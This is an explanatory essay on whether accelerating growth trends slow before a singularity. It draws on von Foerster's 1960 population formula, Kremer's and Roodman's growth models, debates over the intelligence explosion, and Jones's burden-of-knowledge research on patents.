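# Why accelerating technological trends might slow before a singularity

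## What it means for a trend to slow before a singularity

A technological singularity is a point at which technological change, if its trend continued, would become infinite or too fast for people to follow. The idea comes from extrapolating trends in technology, population and economic output, some of which have grown at a rising percentage rate over long periods. A curve of that kind can reach infinity at a definite date if extended, but extending it assumes that whatever drove the growth in the past will keep driving it. One reason to doubt this is that people have to discover new technologies, learn to use them, pay for them and decide which ones to allow, and they can do only so much of this in a year. If that is right, these human limits will slow such trends before any singularity, and well before physical limits would.

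### Meanings of "singularity"

The term "singularity" entered this subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Von Neumann had already written about limits to acceleration in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune. He argued that the industrial revolution had met an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth century. In his view, the limit was on the geographical and political room industry had left to expand into, not on technological progress itself.

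In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

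The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge then popularized the term. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's mechanism but stressed a different consequence, that once superhuman minds drive progress, people can no longer forecast it because their old models stop applying. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, with three main groupings: accelerating change (exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing alongside it), the intelligence explosion, and the prediction horizon, which is Vinge's point about forecasting. Two of the less common meanings also matter for a slowdown. One is literally infinite progress, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, find plausible. The other is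 the moment when change stops speeding up and begins to slow, so under this meaning the slowdown is itself the singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the main meanings of "singularity" support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, extending today's trend in computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can forecast beyond that arrival. It also contradicts Good's claim that progress would speed up once those machines took over the design work.

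Anyone who claims that trends will slow therefore has to say which idea of the singularity they are disputing. If it is accelerating change, their claim is about growth rates. To dispute the intelligence explosion, they also have to assume that people will remain a necessary part of the process that improves the machines.

### One equation and the curves it produces

A single equation covers most of the growth patterns at issue:

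dA/dt = gA^φ

In the equation dA/dt = gA^φ, A is the level of technology, or whatever other measure a forecaster cares about, and dA/dt is how much A gains per year. The constant g sets the overall pace, and the exponent φ (phi) is how strongly the present level of A feeds back into further gains. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, gA^(φ−1).

With φ below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), works through the cases in different notation. A grows with the square of time when φ = ½ and linearly when φ = 0.

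When φ equals 1, the percentage growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a bank account earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23. Each doubling takes as long as the last, so an exponential curve never reaches infinity, however steep it looks on a chart.

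When φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises over time and growth is hyperbolic. Doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), a study of patent growth, gives the formula for the date. Starting from A₀, A becomes infinite after 1/((φ−1)gA₀^(φ−1)) years. This time is very sensitive to φ. If g is 0.02 and A₀ is 1, it is 50 years for φ = 2 and 500 years for φ = 1.1.

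The exponent has to describe the whole feedback loop, including the money and people that research draws on. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) examines a model in which knowledge and capital both feed research. If capital stays constant, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the exponent on knowledge is above 1. If capital grows along with knowledge, the two exponents only need to add up to more than 1. A hyperbolic trend can therefore drop to a slower kind of growth when one input stops growing, even if research itself works exactly as before.

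Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which yields a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially). A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it looks, because curves that never reach infinity can have one too.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, subtracts a term from the equation for exponential growth. Ord writes it as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate and K is a ceiling. While A is small, the subtracted term hardly matters and the curve is close to exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero. Sandberg suggested that knowledge would follow such a curve if the universe held only a finite number of useful facts and each discovery made the next one harder.

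Hardly anyone expects the literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models believes in it, and Sandberg compared it to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, argued in 2007 that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, which rules out φ above 1. They also rejected φ below 1, because knowledge would then have started from zero at some date in the past. That left only exponential growth. Sandberg objected that a model can be useful without holding for all time. A hyperbola can fit well for centuries and fail before its infinite date. His objection seems right, but it leaves open when and why the fit fails.

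People mainly disagree about how high growth rates will climb before they stop rising. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population growth had once risen from 0.001% a year to 1%, a pattern that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had put into an equation in 1960. Christiano agreed that rates cannot rise forever, but considered it an open question whether they could reach 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would call a large enough rise a singularity.

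### A trend with a cap on it

If φ = 2, g = 0.02 and A starts at 1, the growth rate is 0.02 times A, so it begins at 2% a year and rises in proportion to A. A first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. The doubling times add up to 50 years, at which point A is infinite.

Now suppose that people can absorb growth of at most 5% a year. Absorbing a new technology means learning to use it, reorganising around it and adapting rules to it. The cap makes no difference for the first 30 years, because growth is still below 5%. At year 30, A is 2.5 and its growth rate reaches 5%, where it stays. A then grows exponentially, doubling about every 14 years. At year 50, when A would have become infinite without the cap, it is about 6.8.

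The table compares this with some other rules, all starting from A = 1 with g = 0.02. The last three follow the φ = 2 curve up to year 30 and then depart from it.

| Rule | Year 30 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = ½ | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4 |
| φ = 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| φ = 2, no cap | 2.5 | infinite | none |
| φ = 2, then at most 5% growth a year | 2.5 | 6.8 | 83 |
| φ = 2, then a fixed gain of 0.125 a year | 2.5 | 5 | 11 |
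| φ = 2, then a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 9.7 |

The 5% case is a slowdown without a plateau. A slowdown is a lasting fall in a trend's growth rate, or an end to that rate's rise, while growth continues. A plateau is the levelling off of one technology or measure near its own ceiling, as in the last row. At year 50 the two cases are still fairly close, at 6.8 and 5.6, and might be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but by year 100 one is more than eight times the other.

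Growth can also remain fast after a slowdown. In the capped case, technology grows at 5% a year from year 30 onwards, faster than at any time before. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish between a permanent rise in the growth rate, growth that accelerates without end, and infinite output in finite time. The capped case ends in a permanent rise, like the one they attribute to the Industrial Revolution, which took global growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

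Both the 5% figure and the assumption that people can absorb a constant percentage are invented. People might instead absorb a constant amount of new material each year, however much they already have. In that case, shown in the row with a fixed gain of 0.125, the percentage rate halves by year 50 and keeps falling. Anyone who argues from absorption has to say which kind of cap they mean, because the predictions soon differ widely.

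At least one historical series has a shape like the 5% case. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) tracks the number of distinct technology codes (the categories under which patents are filed) and finds rapid growth until about 1860 and exponential growth afterwards. The shape alone does not show why growth changed, and a count of categories is only a rough measure of technology.

### Where people can set the pace

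A human limit caps the pace of change because of what people can learn, adopt, pay for or steer, rather than because of physics. It can apply at several steps between an idea and its effects.

Discovery is the earliest of these steps. Researchers have to learn a field before they can add to it, and Ulam reports that by the 1950s von Neumann regretted that no one person could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. Vinge described a limit at this step in computing. If engineers could not automate the design work behind better hardware, he wrote, its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that nobody could improve further.

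Adoption comes after invention and can fail even if invention continues. Vinge thought that technological progress without superhuman minds would lead to "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", with inventions piling up faster than people put them to use. A measure of inventions could then keep accelerating for a while as a measure of output flattened. The gap would probably not widen forever, because researchers need the latest tools to make the next ones, so slow adoption among them would also slow invention.

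Technological progress also needs funding. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth has a slow mode and a fast one. In the slow mode, people's discount rates (how strongly they prefer income now to income later) limit the returns on investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that people save a very large share of their income, and only total wealth limits what they can invest. In Hanson's model, then, people's preference for income now stops being a limit once technology becomes profitable enough.

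Steering means deciding which changes to pursue, checking their results, and correcting or stopping them. At this step, people may hold back a change even if they could afford it and learn to use it. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI systems that help build their successors, such as a monthly limit on capability gains and enforced pauses at set capability levels.

The ultimate physical limits on growth are too distant to explain a slowdown this century. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on resources must eventually become slower than any exponential. Physics also limits the information a system can hold, to around 10^43 bits for one that weighs a kilogram and measures a metre. Nearer physical constraints, such as the time it takes to build a factory or grow a crop,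 could explain a slowdown this century.

Ord's treatment of time applies to both kinds of limit. He defines the generation time as the time a feedback loop takes to go from one improvement to the next that builds on it. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvements grow. A can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A month of human review or manufacturing in every round would prevent that, but people can shorten the review, or hand it to machines, more easily than they can speed up a physical process.

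## The case for continued acceleration, and why world population slowed

World population is the best-known example of a trend that was projected to reach infinity on a specific date but slowed first. In November 1960, *Science* published a formula for it by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The formula fitted population estimates going back to the time of Christ, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people were alive a month before it, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

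Some people who think technology could keep accelerating base their case on why population growth slowed. They argue that growth rates rose for thousands of years because better technology supported more people, who developed more technology. In their view, this feedback stopped in the twentieth century, when greater wealth no longer led people to have more children, and machines that can do research would restart it.

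### The 1960 formula

A population model usually starts from dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. If a falls steadily as N rises, the population follows a logistic curve. Fruit fly populations in milk bottles follow this curve fairly well.

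Von Foerster and his students assumed the opposite for people. People can communicate and form coalitions, so the three treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would be better at protecting itself against hazards and improving its living conditions, so a would rise with N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k) and estimated a₀ and k from the data.

Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k). This is the equation dA/dt = gA^φ again, with N in place of A and φ equal to 1 + 1/k. The best fit to 24 estimates of world population had k at 0.99, which makes φ almost exactly 2. The solution is

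N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after it about 17.

Von Foerster and his coauthors gave the date an error of five and a half years, so the exact day was mostly a joke. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that it was also von Foerster's birthday. TIME (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population. But the fit itself was serious, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years.

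The table compares the formula with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1974 come from Popular Science's dates for each doubling, and the later ones are United Nations estimates. The last column shows the growth rate needed that year to stay on the curve.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
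| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14% |

The article's forecast held up well for three decades, although critics wrote to *Science* calling the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the forecast beat most demographers' projections throughout the 1970s and 1980s. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists follow-ups that include his own 1987 note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

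Accounts differ on when the formula failed. SciTechDaily puts it at around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, but he is referring to the growth rate, while the other two are referring to the number of people. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science. Population was already above the curve in 1960, at about 3 billion against 2.8 billion, and it kept growing faster than the formula required for some years, so the curve took about 30 years to catch up.

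This delay matters for anyone who judges a trend by its level. In 1987 world population was above a projection that rose to infinity, although the acceleration that the projection assumed had ended a generation earlier.

### Why population growth slowed

Growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they starved. The earlier rise in the growth rate had come mainly from falling death rates. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive. But death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Birth rates also fell as families moved to cities, where children cost money and don't help on the farm, and as women gained education, paid work and access to contraception.

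Global fertility is now close to the level at which population stops growing in the long run. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports a United Nations figure of 2.23 children per woman for 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the rate is no higher than 2.19, just under the 2.20 they estimate a stable population needs. They admit that measurement error could explain a gap this small. The forecasts of peak population differ more, with the United Nations expecting 10.29 billion in 2084 and the economists about nine billion around 2056.

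Von Foerster's group correctly argued that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s, but new farming methods raised harvests. The von Foerster formula failed because people who had enough to eat, and whose children mostly survived, chose smaller families.

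"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" did foresee that people might control births. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. The paper calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half, or slightly more than two children per family, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as ways to do it. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so SciTechDaily describes the world as having done what the paper recommended.

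That gives them a little too much credit. They got the size of the necessary change right, but they expected control to be extraordinarily difficult and had in mind a mechanism that society would set up deliberately. They did not predict that the change would come about mostly through the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of families. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds it unclear whether they meant birth control or coercion. Some governments did use coercion, notably China with its one-child policy and India with its forced sterilisations, but Spears believes that birth rates would probably have fallen without these policies.

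Biological limits would have kept population from following the curve anyway. Alexander treats one doubling per generation as the fastest that population can grow, even with unlimited resources. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is about 2.8% a year, and the formula's growth rate passes it in 1991. A population growing at the maximum rate would have grown exponentially from then on, as in the earlier example of growth capped at 5% a year. Families' choices slowed growth much further, to below 1% a year today, and put population on course to peak.

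Spears goes further and denies that there was ever an accelerating loop. He told Popular Science that von Foerster's assumption was "based on a misunderstanding of where population growth comes from", since the boom was a one-off result of falling mortality. This explains the last two centuries well, but it fits less easily with the slow rise in growth rates before modern medicine, although the earlier population estimates are rough. A defender of the loop can also reply that sanitation and germ theory were discoveries, and that a larger population made them more likely. A good fit to a hyperbola cannot settle this, because it does not show why the growth rate rose.

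### Kremer, Roodman and the broken loop

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of the loop. Once somebody has an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger population produces more ideas for all its members. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence. Under these assumptions, better technology increases the population without making people richer.

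With A for technology and P for population, the first assumption is dA/dt = cPA, where c is a constant. The second is that P rises with A, which a simple version writes as P = A^η, with η (eta) above zero. Together they give dA/dt = cA^(1+η). The exponent φ is 1 + η, which is above 1, so growth is hyperbolic. If population stays fixed, φ is 1 and growth is only exponential. In this model, the growth rate rises only as long as better technology leads to more people.

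Kremer tested whether more people produce more ideas by comparing regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If they do, the regions that started with larger populations should have advanced faster, and by about 1500 they had. The connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa was the most advanced and most densely populated, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. The order is striking, but it contains only five cases, and larger landmasses also have more plants and animals that people can domesticate.

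In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His model included random variation in growth at every step, so it produced a range of possible futures rather than a single date like von Foerster's. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than decades of steady growth suggest, though he did not expect output to become infinite. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than the model would have predicted.

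Alexander explains this shortfall by the change in population. He plots how long the world economy took to double throughout history and finds that the doubling time shrank until about 1960, on a trend that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century, and then stopped shrinking. He argues that because discoveries come from people, technology and the economy stopped growing hyperbolically once population did. He credits most of the good ideas in his essay to a conversation with Paul Christiano.

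In this account, the Industrial Revolution hardly changed the trend in total output, but growth began to raise incomes as well as population. Before it, a richer society had more people at the same standard of living. Christiano suggests that in England from about 1650, technology began to improve faster than people could reproduce, so incomes rose too. Machines partly made up for the shortfall in people by letting each worker do more, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things", and money that had once fed future inventors now went into equipment.

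The long straight line on Alexander's chart is weaker evidence than he makes it sound. He writes that an Egyptian, a Roman or a medieval economist with modern methods would each have predicted infinite output in about the early twenty-first century. But in a 2026 essay in *Science*, reported by *Nautilus*, the economist Javier Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Alexander admits that his argument depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. When he looks at Britain alone, he finds a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

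The timing is also a problem. Population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but it has still nearly tripled since 1960. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology should have nearly tripled too. A much larger share of those people also went to university and into research. Yet by Alexander's own account, growth did not speed up. The break in the loop cannot explain this unless new ideas also became harder to find.

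The model can include the fact that ideas get harder to find by changing the first assumption to dA/dt = cPA^θ, where θ (theta) is below 1, so that the same number of people produces a smaller percentage gain as technology advances. When P = A^η, the exponent for the whole loop becomes φ = θ + η. If θ is 0.5 and η is 1, φ is 1.5 and growth is still hyperbolic. If population then stops growing, φ drops to 0.5 and the growth rate falls year after year. Alexander expects constant growth of about 2% "for the rest of time", which is too optimistic if θ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays constant.

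So the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent acceleration only if it outweighed the growth in the number of researchers that better technology makes possible. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is sceptical of any singularity in AI, acknowledges in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Roodman's model already allows for falling research productivity.

### Machines that do research

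Alexander thinks AI could restore the link that broke. In the old loop, more money bought more food, which fed more people, some of whom made discoveries. With AI systems that can do research, more money buys more computers, which run more AI researchers. He points out that these don't have to be much smarter than people, as long as their number grows with the money available. In the equation, the number of AI researchers replaces P, and if it rises fast enough with A, φ is above 1 again. He expects some other bottleneck to stop growth eventually, but thinks "things could get very strange" first.

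Machines also avoid the limits that slowed population growth. A child needs about two decades to become a researcher, while a copy of a program can start work as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Parents in rich countries pay most of the cost of raising a child and get little of the child's later income, whereas a company keeps the return from a profitable machine researcher. The fall in fertility is therefore not a direct precedent for a fall in spending on AI.

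The slowdown in population growth shows that greater wealth need not go into whatever produced it. People still decide how much of their income to spend on machine researchers, and what those machines may do. The feedback loop also remains incomplete if machines can do only part of the research, because the number of human researchers still limits the rest. How much research AI systems can do on their own is an empirical question.

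In Alexander's account, researchers become more numerous. In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, they also become better, because each machine designs a better one. Good concluded that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument also needs a premise about how large each improvement is compared with the last. If every machine designs a successor that is 10% better, capability grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, every machine still improves on its designer, but the total gain never passes about 21%.

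The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010, proposing that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises in the same proportion. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both objections seem right. Chalmers's example shows that returns to design ability can be high at one moment, but an intelligence explosion requires them to stay high through many rounds of improvement.

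The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a coming singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), offered a historical reason to expect this. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but people respond to the approaching limit by finding a replacement, which starts a new S-curve higher up. He called these successive technologies paradigms and counted five in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar rose at an increasing rate through all five.

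Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a general slowdown from the limits of a single technology. But whether the next paradigm arrives in time depends on how many people are looking for it and how hard it is to find. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, expects the sequence of paradigms as a whole to flatten. World population growth also shows that new technologies can keep arriving while the trend they supported slows. Farming methods kept improving after 1960, which raised the number of people the world could feed, but families no longer grew to match.

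### Do greater efforts bring smaller gains?

In "The Slowdown Hypothesis" (2012), the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued against an intelligence explosion. They saw no compelling philosophical objection to machines with human-like intelligence, but the recent history of neuroscience and AI suggested to them that progress was slowing as researchers approached that goal, with more effort producing less additional intelligence. The long run of progress in neural networks that led to today's AI systems was just beginning when they wrote. But the money and computing power going into AI also rose enormously over those years, so fast progress does not show that each unit of effort produces as much as it used to.

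Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a comment printed with the chapter, that diminishing returns, though easy to assume, are hard to reconcile with history. If greater intelligence were increasingly hard to produce, evolution should have taken far longer to get from Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, to modern people than from the first brains to Australopithecus. But the first brains appeared hundreds of millions of years before Australopithecus, and modern people followed it within only a few million years. He argued that selection pressure had stayed about the same throughout, while its output in intelligence had increased.

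Yudkowsky then compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases 1.0006 new neutrons on average, the reaction grows exponentially until something outside it, such as cadmium rods, absorbs the surplus. People have so far supplied the intelligence that improves machines. Once machines supply it, each gain feeds into the next, and only a very sharp fall in returns just above the human level would prevent an intelligence explosion. He said that nobody had produced a realistic model that fits the history of humans and technology without predicting such an explosion.

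Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is the stronger half of his argument. Once animals had complex brains, further gains in intelligence did not take longer and longer. This is still hard to turn into a growth law, because biologists have no agreed scale for the intelligence of Australopithecus, and natural selection could build on hundreds of millions of years of earlier changes to nerves, hands and social life. The population figures and Kremer's model undermine the other half, his claim that roughly constant inputs to technology produced increasing outputs, because the inputs also grew. World population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and the number of researchers has grown much faster.

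Computer chips are a clear example. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Research productivity also fell in drug development. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

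Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made. He accepts that AI systems could avoid one cause of falling productivity, the difficulty people have in learning and retaining large amounts of knowledge. His main point holds, but it does not show that growth would slow. In the equation, it means that θ is below 1 for machines as well as people. Acceleration then depends on η, which measures how strongly better technology increases the number and quality of machine researchers. Increasing research effort eighteenfold was hard when it meant hiring more engineers, but it would be easier if the number of machine researchers could double every year. Nobody has a good estimate of η for a world in which machines do all the research.

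Bottlenecks are a more serious threat to the loop, because they can limit progress however many machines there are. Thorstad gives the example of a program made up of several processes. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times faster. Better AI also needs mines, power stations and chip factories, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a reason to doubt an explosion within days or weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt one over decades, since people can build more factories and find ways around some bottlenecks.

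Thorstad's evidence on computing power is less convincing. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially. But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for a definition of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same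 factor.

Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts such growth, because it would have to be extremely fast and sustained. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes less than 18 months. Alexander's long record is partial evidence for such growth, since it suggests growth rates can rise for centuries. But those rates rose from a tiny fraction of a percent to a few percent a year, and the record contains no example of the world economy doubling every year, let alone every month.

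The two writers also address different claims. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Alexander's loop requires only a growing number of machines that do research about as well as people do, and it could raise economic growth far above today's rate without producing the machines that Thorstad doubts. Thorstad deliberately leaves weaker economic claims out of his argument, calling them highly contentious but worthy of serious consideration.

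## Limits on what human minds can learn and attend to

The number of researchers has grown much faster than their results. One explanation is that the easy discoveries are running out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Another is that plenty remains to discover, but people have to learn more and more before they can discover any of it. This second explanation describes a human limit, because people learn slowly and have only so many working years, while a shortage of easy discoveries would hold back machines too. Even fully trained researchers can read only a small share of what their colleagues publish.

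### The burden of knowledge

Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, added that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. People can't transfer an education the way they can transfer a machine, so each generation starts with almost no knowledge and has to learn its way to the frontier.

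Researchers can cope by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who could do it.

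Jones modeled these choices by representing the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs as a circle, with each inventor learning one arc. Learning takes more effort when the arc is wider or the knowledge is deeper, and the knowledge deepens as technology advances. A wider arc gives an inventor more ideas because he has more facts and methods to combine. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the whole circle, so inventors who each cover two-fifths of it must work in teams of three.

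People in the model study more as technology makes them richer. But if knowledge deepens faster than their education grows, each generation specializes more narrowly than the last. Its members then each have fewer ideas and work in larger teams.

The effect on growth fits into the equation dA/dt = cPA^θ from the discussion of population, with P now standing for the number of researchers. Leaving aside duplicated work, Jones's model gives

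θ = o − bs

Here o measures how much existing technology helps researchers find the next idea, and it is negative if ideas are running out. When technology advances by 1%, expertise narrows by s%, and each 1% of narrowing reduces a researcher's output by b%. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology's growth rate settles at n/(1 − θ).

Suppose o is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Without narrowing, technology grows by 2% a year. If b is 1 and s is 0.5, θ falls to zero and technology grows by only 1% a year. In this invented example, the burden can slow growth without stopping it, as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

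Teamwork only partly makes up for specialization. Jones assumed that forming and running teams takes no resources, but output per person still falls in his model, because teams supply the skills each specialist lacks but not the ideas that people with broader knowledge would have had. Real teams also spend time on meetings and disagreements.

Jones looked for these effects in about 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. To measure specialisation, he checked how often people who patented alone switched between 414 classes from one patent to the next. Their chance of switching fell by about 6% per decade. He also obtained birth dates for some 55,000 inventors, drawn from public records. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first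 patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

He then compared fields by the depth of knowledge behind their patents, which he estimated by counting the patents each one cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors were about 29 at their first patent in almost every field, from furniture to nuclear technology.

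That last result is surprising if deeper knowledge simply requires longer study. Jones proposes that fewer people enter the deep fields, so those who do face less competition and earn enough to make up for the harder learning. People in every field therefore study for about the same length of time, and those in deep fields specialise more. This is plausible, but Jones designed the model to account for the facts he had found, so those facts are not an independent test of it.

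Each trend could also have other causes. Cheaper travel and communication make teams easier to run, and companies may have begun to list more people on each patent. The sample of birth dates covers only about 7.5% of American inventors, all of whom had at some point applied for a patent while they still owned the rights. Jones's best evidence is that people studied longer while their expertise narrowed. If they were studying longer only because they could afford to, their expertise should have broadened.

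Jones mentions some developments that could reduce or offset the burden of knowledge. New technology could open up opportunities fast enough to outweigh it, a scientific revolution could replace many separate facts with a simpler theory, and better teaching could shorten training. Tools also help when they let people use knowledge they have not learned. For example, a biologist can now look up a predicted protein structure without knowing how to determine one in the laboratory. But researchers had textbooks, computers and databases throughout the period Jones studied, and the age at first patent still rose.

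### How many researchers a steady trend needs

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the fall in research productivity directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a university degree. If companies spend $10 million on research into a crop and male graduates earn $100,000 on average, the crop has 100 effective researchers. If it takes 200 to achieve the same percentage growth twenty years later, research productivity has halved.

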